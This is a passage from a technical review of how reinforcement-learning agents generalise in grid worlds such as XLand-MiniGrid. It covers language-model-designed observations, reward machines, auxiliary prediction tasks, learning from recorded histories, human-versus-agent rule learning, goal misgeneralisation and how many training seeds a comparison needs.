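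Hidden information therefore can't be the only reason why agents do badly on this benchmark. If it were, an agent with the complete ruleset should have earned a reasonable reward on at least 80 per cent of the new tasks. But several explanations remain:

- The agent never learned to read unfamiliar rulesets.
- It can read them but can't plan a series of reactions.
- It hardly ever earned a reward on the harder training tasks, so it had nothing to learn from.

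Scores on training tasks with the same number of rules would show whether the trouble is limited to unfamiliar rulesets.

A similar experiment, done to prepare the *XLand-100B* dataset, went better. The researchers trained an agent on about 65,000 medium tasks in a single room for 25 billion steps, and the agent could also see each task's ruleset. They judged that it generalised "quite well" to new tasks at the first attempt, though this is a looser standard than the 20th percentile. An agent can evidently learn to use written rules on tasks it has not practised, at least when it doesn't have to search several rooms.

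### Discovery or following instructions

Showing the agent the whole ruleset, as in AdA's probes with visible rules, tests its ability to follow instructions rather than discover rules. This can still test generalisation, because the instructions may be new.

It also matters when researchers use the simulator's information about a ruleset. If they use it only in training, the agent still has to discover each new task for itself, but if the agent receives it as input during the test, it has less to discover.

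### Pictures instead of codes

Nikulin and colleagues also changed the form of the observation while keeping the content the same. The agent received its view as a 224 by 224 pixel colour image instead of as codes for type and colour.

One reason to give the agent pictures is that an object type missing from training has no trained embedding. If no training task contains a star, for example, the star's embedding keeps its random starting values, so a red star in a test gives the network a familiar signal for red but a meaningless one for the type. In a picture, a star has edges and corners like those of other shapes, which give the network some usable information.

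The picture experiment did not test this advantage, because it used the standard benchmarks, in which all the types and colours also appear in training. The agents' 20th percentile score was near zero, and Nikulin and colleagues concluded that pictures make the benchmarks harder.

Part of the difficulty may come from shorter training. With pictures, one graphics processor could run only 1,024 grids at a time, at about 20,000 steps per second. At that speed, the main experiment's 10 billion steps would take nearly six days, compared with three to five hours for agents that use codes. Nikulin and colleagues considered runs of more than 250 million steps too long, so the agents that used pictures probably trained for about a fortieth as many steps.

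Researchers could test the argument about embeddings by removing all stars from training and then comparing both kinds of agent on tasks with stars, after the same number of steps. Even an agent that recognises the star as an object would have to find out what it does, since this changes from task to task.

### Observations designed by a language model

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, went much further and had a language model redesign the observation and the reward. Their system, LIMEN, works like this:

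1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of the task and writes two short programs. One calculates the agent's observation from the complete state of the simulator, and the other calculates a reward for each step.
2. A new agent trains with these programs. Weak candidates drop out after a short run, and the rest train with three seeds.
3. The language model receives an earlier pair of programs with its success rate, along with other good programs and recent failures, and writes an improved version.
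4. The system repeats this until it has tried 30 candidates.

Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three XLand-MiniGrid tasks. They retrained agents with the best programs on ten new seeds and compared them with agents for which LIMEN had redesigned only the reward.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Both redesigned | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | pick up a blue pyramid | 99% | not given |
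| Medium | put a yellow pyramid next to a green square | 99% | 19% |
| Hard | pick up a blue pyramid, which becomes a green ball, and put the ball next to a yellow hex in a grid of four rooms | 85% | 1% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the reward-only figures as 2 and 4 per cent, but these agents mostly failed by either set of figures.) With only the observation redesigned, agents reached 100 per cent on the easy task and 99 per cent on the medium one. Jaswal and colleagues conclude that the observation is the main obstacle in these grid tasks, whereas in a robot-arm task it was the reward.

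The observation for the hard task helped so much because it removed the agent's need to search, remember or plan. Its program scans the whole grid, including rooms the agent cannot see, and reports where the pyramid and the hex are. It also finds the nearest free cell beside the hex, and switches the agent's target from the pyramid to the hex once the agent holds the ball. The agent only has to walk to the target and pick things up or put them down.

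These results show that the agent could learn to carry out a task once a program had done everything else. The programs supply locations, distances and the current stage of the task all at once, so we can't tell which part of the help mattered most. Training was also short, at 2 to 6 million steps in the final runs. The RL² baseline trained more than a thousand times as long, and an agent with the ordinary view might learn these tasks too with that much training.

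Each agent was tested on the task it was trained on, with objects in new places, so there are no scores for unseen rulesets. The programs also refer to particular objects, such as the blue pyramid, so a new ruleset would need new programs, which would mean repeating the search and the training.

The search was unreliable on the hard task. Of five searches with different seeds, two reached 76 and 69 per cent and three stayed below 10 per cent. The main result apparently comes from the best of the five. Still, the search improved a lot on the language model's first ideas. When Jaswal and colleagues had the model write 30 separate pairs of programs without feedback, agents averaged 2.1 per cent on the medium task and 0.8 per cent on the hard one.

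### Subgoals from a reward machine

*ARM-FM* gives the agent one instruction at a time. A foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, reads a description of the task and writes a reward machine. This is a list of subtasks, with conditions for moving from one to the next and a reward for each move. For the pyramid task, it could look like this:

1. "Pick up the blue pyramid." When the agent holds it, the machine gives 0.1 points and moves to the second subtask.
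2. "Put the pyramid next to the purple square." When the red ball appears, the machine gives another 0.1 points and moves on.
3. "Pick up the red ball." This earns 0.1 points too.
4. "Put the red ball next to the green ball." This completes the task and earns the main reward.

If the agent drops the pyramid in the wrong place, the machine should return to the first subtask and subtract the 0.1 points. Otherwise the agent could gain points indefinitely by repeatedly picking up and dropping the pyramid. The researchers prove that the extra rewards do not change the best policy as long as no such loop yields a net gain and the final reward is larger than the total the agent could collect without finishing.

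The foundation model also writes the code that detects each event. The agent receives its usual observation and an embedding of the current instruction. Instructions with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so practising "pick up a red key" should help the agent follow "pick up a blue key".

The 1,000 tasks from the medium benchmark tested the foundation models rather than the agents. Open-weight models of various sizes wrote a reward machine for each task, and another language model judged whether the machine and its code were correct. Larger models made fewer mistakes, although a language model judge can overlook errors. The agents in the multi-task experiment trained on no more than ten of these tasks.

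In that experiment, one agent trained on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tasks at once, with three seeds. The researchers compared four versions:

| Rewards for subtasks | Current instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | fails as the number of tasks grows |
| no | yes | learns a little, but gets worse quickly with more tasks |
| yes | no | learns several tasks, but struggles because it doesn't know the current subgoal |
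| yes | yes | keeps a high success rate with ten tasks |

The agent needed both instructions and rewards for subtasks. An instruction helps little if the agent rarely earns a reward for following it, and subtask rewards are confusing if the agent can't tell which subtask it is on. However, these scores are from training tasks.

The evidence on unseen tasks is a single demonstration. An agent trained on two tasks and then faced a third, made up of subgoals like those it had practised. The foundation model wrote a new reward machine for the third task, and the agent solved it without more training. The reward machine tracked the agent's progress and supplied each instruction at the right moment. The agent showed that it could carry out familiar instructions in a new combination, while the foundation model did the planning.

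### Learning to describe the situation

In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent never receives the extra information as input. Instead, the network has to predict it during training. At every step it fills in the blanks in a short text about the agent's situation:

- its position and the direction it is facing
- the goal
- the current subgoal
- its last action, and whether this brought it closer to success
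- what it is carrying

The simulator supplies most of the correct answers. A program finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal through the rules. "Closer" and "farther" come from the agent's own estimate of its future reward. Wrong predictions add to the error that training reduces, so training pushes the network to keep track of these things even when the agent earns no reward. The policy can work without the description, so the agent could face a new ruleset with no help.

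The researchers compared this method, STRAT, with the same agent without the extra predictions. Each agent trained on one task for 10 million steps, and each of the four task families had 15 tasks.

| Family | What the task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Placed | reach or hold an object that is already on the grid | both agents solve it |
| Go-hold | make the object by walking up to things or picking them up, then reach or hold it | STRAT is better on all 15 tasks |
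| Beside | make the object in the same way, then put it next to another | STRAT is better on 6 tasks, and neither agent solves the rest |
| Align | line up two objects to make something along the way | neither agent solves it |

The researchers also tried shorter descriptions on two of the Go-hold tasks. Predicting only the goal and subgoal was little or no help, and on one of the tasks the agent's average return was around 0.1. Predicting only the position and the last action worked well.

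Knowing the goal may still be useful. Each agent trained on a single ruleset, so the goal never changed, and the network could predict it correctly without learning anything about the agent's surroundings. Predicting the agent's position required keeping track of its movements. If an agent trained on many rulesets, the goal would vary, and predicting it might help much more.

The researchers also found it easier to tell from STRAT's internal state than from the ordinary agent's whether the target was in view and which subgoal the agent had reached. In the ordinary agent, information about the subgoal did not build up at all. But an agent that never gets past the first subgoal has little opportunity to learn about the others, so the missing information could be a result of its failure as well as a cause.

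STRAT shows that agents can fail on fairly short tasks because they learn too little from reward alone about where they are and what they have done. Its scores are all for tasks the agents trained on, so they don't show whether the same problem also explains failures on new rulesets.

### Learning from recorded histories

Another source of information is the experience of other agents. The XLand-100B dataset contains learning histories, complete records of agents improving at a task from their early attempts to their last. The researchers made it in three stages:

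1. They trained the agent with visible rulesets described above. Starting from scratch, an agent often earned no reward at all on the hardest tasks.
2. They trained a copy of this agent on each of about 30,000 medium tasks for a billion steps. The ruleset was now hidden, because an agent that could read it might have succeeded immediately and left no record of learning. Each copy practised in 8,192 grids at once, and the researchers recorded 32 of them.
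3. They had the final version of each agent label every recorded step with the action it would have taken. They then removed damaged recordings and tasks on which the final return was below 0.3.

This left 28,876 tasks, with about 122,000 steps in each history and 113 billion in total. Recording them took 50,000 GPU hours. A smaller dataset covers 10,000 trivial tasks, for which the agents started from scratch.

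The recorded tasks are easier on average than the full set because low-scoring ones were removed. Many histories also begin with a fairly high reward because the agents had already practised on other tasks. The researchers point out that this could make the recordings less useful, since they contain less early exploration to learn from.

Algorithm Distillation trains a Transformer on each dataset to predict the recorded agent's next action from a stretch of history that covers several trials. Because the agent does better in later trials than in earlier ones, the Transformer should learn to improve as well. At test time it receives only its own actions, observations and rewards, so it has to work out what each new task is.

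The researchers tested the Transformers on 1,024 unseen tasks for 500 trials each. With the trivial dataset, the average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. With the medium dataset, it rose faster to a similar level. The recorded agents had reached 0.915 and 0.894 on their own tasks. The Transformers clearly learned something from experience, but slowly. On a trivial task, a systematic search among the four or five objects should need far fewer than 500 trials.

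Only part of this shortfall can come from poor generalisation, because Algorithm Distillation had not yet learned to solve all of its own training tasks. On tasks from the medium training set, it solved simple rulesets but did worse as the number of rules increased. In a separate comparison, returns increased as the training set grew from 100 to 3,000 tasks.

### One missing fact

The researchers also tried the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which receives examples from a task in any order and learns to predict the best action for the current situation. It showed no sign of adapting, even on trivial tasks. The researchers suspected that it could not cope with partial observability and tested this by adding one fact to the agent's observation.

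One experiment used a much simpler grid world, Dark Key-to-Door, in which the agent sees only its own position. It gets one point for finding an invisible key and another for then reaching an invisible door. In one version, the observation also includes whether the agent has found the key. The method came close to the full two points with this information, but levelled off at an average of about one point without it, so the agent found the key but not the door.

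At test time, the method's examples come only from earlier trials, so the agent has no information about whether it already has the key in the current trial. The two versions of Key-to-Door differed only in whether the agent was given this fact, which is good evidence that its absence caused the failure. The same weakness probably contributes to the failure in XLand-MiniGrid, where the agent also has to remember what it has done and what is out of view.

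### Imitation or reward

Later work has changed what the Transformer learns from the recordings. Algorithm Distillation trains it to copy the recorded agents, including their mistakes. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* keeps essentially the same network but trains it to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The network then picks the action with the highest estimate. The paper also adds the number of steps taken and a signal for the end of each trial to the input.

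The researchers compared the methods on trivial XLand-MiniGrid tasks and on many small datasets from Key-to-Door and from Dark Room, where the agent has to find an invisible target. The test targets were new, and an agent could find them only by exploring.

| Method | Average improvement over Algorithm Distillation on new targets |
|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 28.8% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 23.7% |
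| Deep Q-network | 16.6% |

The first two methods are designed for learning from recordings. A network can easily overestimate an action that rarely appears in its data, and these two methods counteract this in different ways. All three methods did about equally well on training targets and differed only on new ones, so a comparison on training targets alone would have missed the differences.

Algorithm Distillation still did slightly better than the first two methods when the data covered only 20 or 40 targets in a small room, with one history for each. The researchers spent less effort tuning the new methods than Algorithm Distillation, so the new methods' average advantage may be an underestimate.

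*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which proposes a more stable version of Algorithm Distillation, describes another weakness of the method. As training continues, the model can begin to rely on its weights and lose its ability to learn from recent experience. This affects how to read its scores, because more training could make the model worse on new tasks even while it continues to improve on the old ones.

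## Tests of whether agents learn the rules or something that goes with them

New tasks from the same generator share its rules and any regularities that accompany them. If the goal object were red in every task, an agent that always fetched red objects would do as well on new tasks as one that worked out each goal. Researchers can tell such agents apart by keeping the regularities and removing the rules, or by separating two features that always coincided in training.

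### A game with hidden shapes

*Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) used a tile-revealing game a little like Battleships. The player sees a 7 by 7 board of tiles, all white except for one red. Clicking a white tile turns it red or blue. The game ends when the player has found all the red tiles, and the aim is to uncover as few blue ones as possible. An agent earns 1 point for each red tile and 10 for the last one. It loses 1 point for each blue tile and 2 for choosing a tile it has already uncovered. Each board is a separate task with a single trial, so the player has to recognise the pattern during play.

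A small grammar, meaning a set of rules for building patterns step by step, generates the boards. Starting from the first red tile, it grows one of three shapes:

- A chain is a straight line that grows by one tile at each end.
- A tree branches. Each step adds two tiles at right angles to each other, and the tiles never form a solid 2 by 2 square.
- A loop consists of adjoining 2 by 2 squares.

After each step, the shape stops growing with probability 1/2. It also stops if the next step would go off the board.

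A player who has recognised a chain can finish the game without uncovering another blue tile. The chain is equally long on both sides of the first tile, and the game ends as soon as the last red tile appears, so the player can safely work outwards in both directions. But an agent could also do fairly well just by learning that red tiles tend to lie next to other red tiles. They do so on new boards too, so a good score on those boards would not show whether the agent had learned the chain rule or only this tendency.

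### Control boards without the grammar

Kumar and colleagues therefore made a control set that keeps such patterns but does not follow the grammar:

1. They hid one tile at a time on the grammar's boards and trained a small neural network to predict its colour from the other 48. It was right about 99 per cent of the time.
2. They started a new board with every tile randomly red or blue.
3. They hid one tile, used the network to calculate the probability that it was red, and coloured it red with that probability. They did this for all 49 tiles in random order.
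4. They repeated step 3 until they had gone over the board 20 times, and kept the result.

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. The two sets of boards did not differ significantly in the number of red tiles, or in how often neighbouring tiles or groups of three matched. A player who relies on such patterns should find both sets about equally hard, while one who uses the grammar should do better on the boards generated from it.

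### People and agents on the two sets

Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each set. Each person played 24 boards without practice. The agents were RL² recurrent networks, which trained on a million boards from one set and then played the same 24 test boards as the people.

People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the grammar boards than on the control boards, while agents uncovered more. People also improved more over the 24 boards when the boards came from the grammar. The grammar could have made a few of the control boards, and people did better on these than on the other control boards, but agents did not.

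Choices within a board fit the same explanation. On grammar boards, people found red tiles more reliably in the second half of the game, as they would if they first identified the shape and then followed it, while the agents' success rate fell. On control boards, the agents' success rate rose in the second half and people's did not.

People beat this agent on both sets of boards, and it did worse than a simple strategy of uncovering a random neighbour of a random red tile, so it might have been a poor player in general. Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a convolutional layer, which processes nearby tiles together. The new agent beat the simple strategy. It also beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the grammar boards, so a general lack of skill can't explain its trouble with the grammar.

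### Further rules

The follow-up, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), used eight rules, each producing a different kind of pattern. One copies a random 3 by 3 pattern to a second place on the board, and another makes the red tiles symmetrical. The others make rectangles, closed outlines, trees, pyramids, crosses and zigzags. Each rule had its own control set, and 50 people played each of the 16 sets, for a total of 800 people.

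Over all eight rules together, people again did better on the boards made by rules, and agents did better on the control boards. The exceptions were symmetrical boards, where people did no better than on their controls, and rectangles and crosses, where agents did significantly better than on the matching controls. According to the paper's introduction, agents were significantly better than people on the control boards. The difference was significant for seven rules taken separately, but not for all eight combined (p = 0.341).

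When choosing a single move on one half-finished symmetrical board, the agent tended to pick a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, whereas most of the ten people who saw the board picked one that had to be red.

The main comparison used separate agents for the rule boards and the control boards, so it shows which set is easier to learn. In a further test, agents trained only on rule boards did at least as well on control boards as on new rule boards for some of the rules. This is more direct evidence that they had learned the patterns that go with the rule.

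### Architecture, training and prior experience

To test whether a different network would learn the rules, Kumar and colleagues tried three others: a Transformer, a recurrent network with an extra memory for past moves, and CoRelNet, which compares every tile with every other. Each trained on 8 million boards, compared with 2 million for the original agent. Overall, all three did better on the control boards than on the rule-based ones. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether another network could learn the rules, and suggest trying ones that work with graphs or explicit symbols.

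How an agent is trained may matter as much as its network. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used 4 by 4 boards made by people. Each person guessed the colour of one hidden tile, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board, and passed the result to the next person. An agent trained on these boards still did better on the control boards, while people did better on the human-made ones.

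The researchers then trained the agent to predict something about the hidden board while it played. The result depended on what it had to predict:

| Extra prediction | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| people's descriptions of the board | better on human-made boards than on controls |
| a list of the red tiles' positions | better overall, but still best on controls |
| a program that draws the board, with reusable parts | better on human-made boards than on controls |
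| a program that draws the board, without reusable parts | no significant difference between the two sets |

When trained with people's descriptions, the agent also did worse on the control boards than it had before. The same network could therefore produce the human pattern of results, but training on reward alone had not led to it. The drop also suggests that the agent had not found the control boards easier before only because a neural network made them. Such boards might be easy for other neural networks for reasons unrelated to rules, but if that were the whole explanation, the agent trained with people's descriptions should have found them easy too.

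People also come to the game with a lifetime of experience with lines and shapes, while the agents start with none. Kumar and colleagues accept this and assume that people already know how to look for simple rules. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of who learns faster, but it still shows that training on a million boards did not teach the agents to look for simple rules as people do. Kumar and colleagues say that a much richer training environment might. They tested only small networks trained from scratch, so we can conclude little from their results about today's large general-purpose models.

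### A matched control for rulesets

The same design could work in XLand-MiniGrid. A researcher could, for example, train a network to predict one hidden number in a ruleset from all the others, then use it to generate control rulesets by changing one number at a time. The controls would have familiar goals and rules in roughly the usual proportions, but no task tree to guarantee that the agent can make the objects it needs. The researcher would have to remove impossible tasks with a solver, then select originals and controls with equally long solutions.

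In an original ruleset, a useful reaction always produces the goal object or an ingredient of the next reaction. An agent that relied on this would do better on the originals than on the controls, while one that had learned only which objects and rules tend to occur together would do about equally well on both.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also handle the rules of its world well and still pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as earning little reward in a new environment because the agent acts competently towards a different goal. An agent that just bumps into walls there has failed to generalise its capabilities instead.

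Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this to happen. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new environments, and there must be a proxy, a second goal that earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but not in the test. Procedural generation helps to meet the first condition, so it can make an agent more competent without removing the proxy.

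To define "acts competently towards a goal", they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula gives the probability of the path if the agent pursues some goal R, averaged over all possible goals with weights η(R). The second gives its probability if the agent follows some fixed set of reactions d, such as always turning left at a wall. Goal misgeneralisation means the reward is low but the first probability is higher on average than the second.

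They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with paths generated by simple programs. The calculation gave a path that led straight to the goal's old position a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, and a path that mostly wandered at random about 7 per cent. It quickly becomes impractical in more complicated worlds, so in experiments with trained agents they judged the agents' goals from behaviour.

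These experiments used modified Procgen games, with 100,000 generated levels for training:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin is always at the right-hand end | the coin is in a random place | ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | the cheese is always in the top right corner | the cheese is in a random place | went to the corner |
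| Maze with a line | the goal is a yellow line | there is a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | there are twice as many chests as keys | there are twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but when they are plentiful, half are useless and fetching them wastes time. Langosco and colleagues show the drop in reward as a curve, without numbers.

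### Working out which goal an agent has

The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

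Researchers also need to know how often an agent would reach the intended object by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a simple baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and a normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Without the baseline, a success rate of 59 per cent might look like evidence that the trained agent had learned to pursue the coin at least some of the time.

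### Colour or shape

The agent's preference for the yellow gem over the red line looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this preference with more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the original comparison was not quite fair, because shrinking the image for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects, reduced the maze to 5 by 5 cells and trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed.

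Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from either its red or its green signal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents relying on green chose the green line and agents relying on red chose the gem. Since both signals work equally well in training, the choice between them is arbitrary.

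With plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. A few agents behaved quite unlike the rest, so an experiment with one or two seeds could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about what agents prefer.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour. They trained 298 agents to reach particular objects in 8 by 8 mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings, with 100 attempts at each.

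The choices were fairly consistent. For the agents trained without distractors, Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. They were right for about 90 per cent of the pairings they had set aside. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first goal after training on the second. If both goals had the same shape, agents learned to value the second goal's new colour less than they otherwise would have.

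Brown and Young used one seed per training sequence, and their network and drawings differed from those in the earlier studies. They attribute the importance of shape to their network, because image networks of this kind tend to favour shape. Neither result is much evidence about the standard XLand-MiniGrid agent, which receives type and colour as separate codes instead of pixels.

### Training that separates the goals

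Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. The problem was harder to remove in the maze with cheese. Agents did better as the region where the cheese could appear grew, but they kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

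In *CoinRun*, the agent keeps learning in the test levels, without reward, and learns to go for the coin. This result is useful, but it doesn't measure how an agent behaves when it first enters those levels.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most

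0.01 × 1 = 0.01

points on average. If training stops within 0.01 points of the best possible score, it may produce this agent. But on a level with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's regret can be as high as 1. A curriculum that looks for high regret should therefore pick out these levels and train on them more often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its score on any mixture of levels from the same space is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, the guarantee weakens by the regret that no single policy could avoid. In XLand-MiniGrid that regret may be large, because the agent has to discover hidden goals and rules.

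They tested the idea in three grid worlds they built. One has the cheese in the corner, one has it on a dish, and the third has keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal differ, using values from 0.001 to 10 per cent as well as 0 and 100 per cent. When training levels were sampled at random, agents needed a share of about 1 per cent to learn the true goal in the dish world and about 10 per cent in the other two. In the corner world, all the regret-based curricula succeeded at 1 per cent.

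The best curriculum, which also edits levels to make new ones, worked at every share above zero when it had the exact regret. When it instead estimated regret from the highest reward the agent had earned on a level, it did worse than random sampling on keys and chests. An agent rarely does very well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate is too low on the levels the agent most needs to practise.

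Learnability, which worked better than estimated regret in the XLand-MiniGrid curriculum studies, could have a similar weakness here. If an agent never reaches the cheese when it is away from the corner, those levels have a learnability of 0, and the curriculum would leave out the levels that could correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not yet studied learnability in this context.

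### If every goal object were red

XLand-MiniGrid's generator chooses colours at random, so red normally says nothing about the goal. The following illustration shows how a researcher could change this. Take trivial tasks with the goal "hold object X", make X red in every training task and allow no red distractors. There are 7 red objects and 63 others, so the number of different training rulesets is

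7 × C(63, 3) = 277,977

In the test, X is any colour except red, and one of the three distractors is red. The objects and the goal type are familiar, so, unlike the test with withheld goal types, this one breaks only the link between red and the goal.

If the goal is hidden, fetching the red object first is a sensible guess, so the later trials matter more. An agent that has learned to search will try the other objects and remember which one brought the reward, while an agent that has learned only to fetch red things will keep picking up the red object first. If the second agent reaches the red object as quickly as it did in training, its skills have generalised but its goal has not. An agent that ignored colour and remembered nothing would pick up the red object first in about a quarter of trials.

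A second group of agents should train on the same number of tasks with goals of all colours, to show what score is possible on the test. The researcher could also show the agent the goal. If it then fetched a red ball when the goal called for a blue key, missing information could not explain the error. The researcher could also let 1 or 10 per cent of the training goals have other colours, to see how many exceptions are enough to prevent this habit.

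A version of keys and chests needs more adjustment, because a trial ends at the first success and the agent can carry only one object. One option is to train an agent on the pyramid task and then add a spare red ball. The quickest solution is then to carry this ball straight to the green ball. An agent that treats the reaction as a goal in itself would still take the pyramid to the purple square first.

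None of the XLand-MiniGrid experiments discussed so far includes any of these tests. The world with the cheese and the dish is a close counterpart to the red objects. The cheese and the dish lie together in most training levels but apart in the test.

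## Noise and hidden causes in measured differences

Most of the evidence so far consists of differences between scores, such as an agent doing worse on new tasks than on familiar ones, or one training method beating another. Such a difference may be due to chance, or may be real but have a different cause from the one the researchers were studying. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Rodrigo Reveron-Fonseca checked for both problems in an XLand-MiniGrid experiment whose result had looked obvious.

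### A 25-point gap

The simple task has a red ball and a green key on a 7 by 7 grid. The agent has 32 steps to pick up the ball and earns the library's usual reward, which decreases the longer the agent takes. The ball is often out of view, so an agent that remembers where it has looked should have an advantage.

Reveron-Fonseca compared two agents, both trained for 200,000 steps with the same 30 training seeds. One uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of recurrent network, and has 11,367 parameters. The other uses a multilayer perceptron, which chooses each action from the current view alone, and has 2,919 parameters.

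On 64 new layouts, the recurrent agent succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and the memory-free agent in 58.9 per cent. The recurrent agent was ahead on 29 of the 30 seeds and level on the other. The average gap was 25.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 20.8 to 29.5), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The recurrent agent also led in a pilot study with three seeds, but the gaps ranged from 17 to 42 points, which left the size of its lead very uncertain.

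### Four kinds of variation

The audit describes the outcome of a trial as a sum:

outcome = average + seed + layout + (seed × layout) + noise

The seed term captures how some training runs produce better agents than others. The layout term captures how some layouts are hard for every run, perhaps because a wall hides the ball. The seed × layout interaction covers runs that happen to be good at particular layouts. The remaining variation is noise. The agent draws each action at random from probabilities that its network computes, so the same network can succeed on a layout once and fail on it the next time.

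To separate noise from real differences between training runs, Reveron-Fonseca saved the networks and played each one three more times on every layout, with new random draws. If a network succeeds on a layout in one replay and fails in another, the difference can only be noise. For the gap in final success, noise made up 25 per cent of the variation between seeds, and real differences made up the rest.

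The audit also recorded a verdict on whether each run had "acquired" the task, which in effect meant scoring at least 75 per cent on two consecutive tests during training. Noise made up 76 per cent of the variation in this verdict. Each test had only 32 trials, so one lucky trial raised the score by 3 points, and a run close to the threshold could pass or fail by luck. At first, 26 of the 30 recurrent runs passed and no memory-free run did. When the saved networks played again, the verdict changed for 8 of the recurrent runs. The 76 per cent figure is uncertain, because the data are compatible with no real differences between the recurrent runs.

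### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds that a paired comparison needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the true gap that the researcher wants to be able to detect and V is the variance of the measured gap from one seed to the next. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of size δ. If each run plays 64 layouts once, V is the seed variance plus 1/64 of the interaction variance and 1/64 of the noise variance.

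The audit's figures imply a V of about 0.0134 for final success, so the gap has a standard deviation of nearly 12 points between seeds. For a gap of 10 points,

n = 7.84 × 0.0134 / 0.1² ≈ 10.5

which means 11 seeds. Half the gap needs four times as many, since δ is squared.

| Measure | Seeds for a 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | 10-point gap, three plays per layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
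| Final success | 43 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Task acquired, yes or no | 369 | 93 | 24 | 46 |

Playing each layout three times halves the number of seeds needed for the verdict but hardly changes the number needed for final success, because extra plays reduce only the noise.

The estimate of three seeds for a 20-point gap is optimistic, because the formula treats the spread as known, while researchers would have to estimate it from only three numbers. One of the audit's tests avoids this problem by calculating how often a gap this large would appear if the sign of each seed's difference were random. Three seeds allow only eight patterns of signs, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six seeds.

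*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning for language models and finds that detecting a 5-point gain requires 16 seeds per method, while a 2-point gain requires about a hundred. The formula must use the spread between independent training runs, not fluctuations within one run.

Training both agents with the same seeds can reduce V. As *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains, a seed that is lucky for one method may also be lucky for the other, and the luck then cancels out in the difference. It seems to have cancelled very little in the audit. The standard deviation between seeds was 8.7 points for the recurrent agent and 8.2 for the memory-free one. If their luck had been completely unrelated, the gap would have a standard deviation of

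√(8.7² + 8.2²) ≈ 12.0

points, almost the same as the actual value.

### New layouts need more layouts

These seed counts apply to comparing two agents on the same 64 layouts, where it doesn't matter much whether the layouts happen to be easy or hard. But a researcher who wants to know how well an agent does on layouts in general has only a sample of 64. Every run shares whatever is unusual about that sample, so training another hundred runs would not correct for it.

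For the memory-free agent, the layout variance was 0.0911. Even with an unlimited number of seeds, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate on new layouts would be

±1.96 × √(0.0911 / 64) ≈ ±7.4 points

To get this down to 5 points, the test would need at least 140 layouts.

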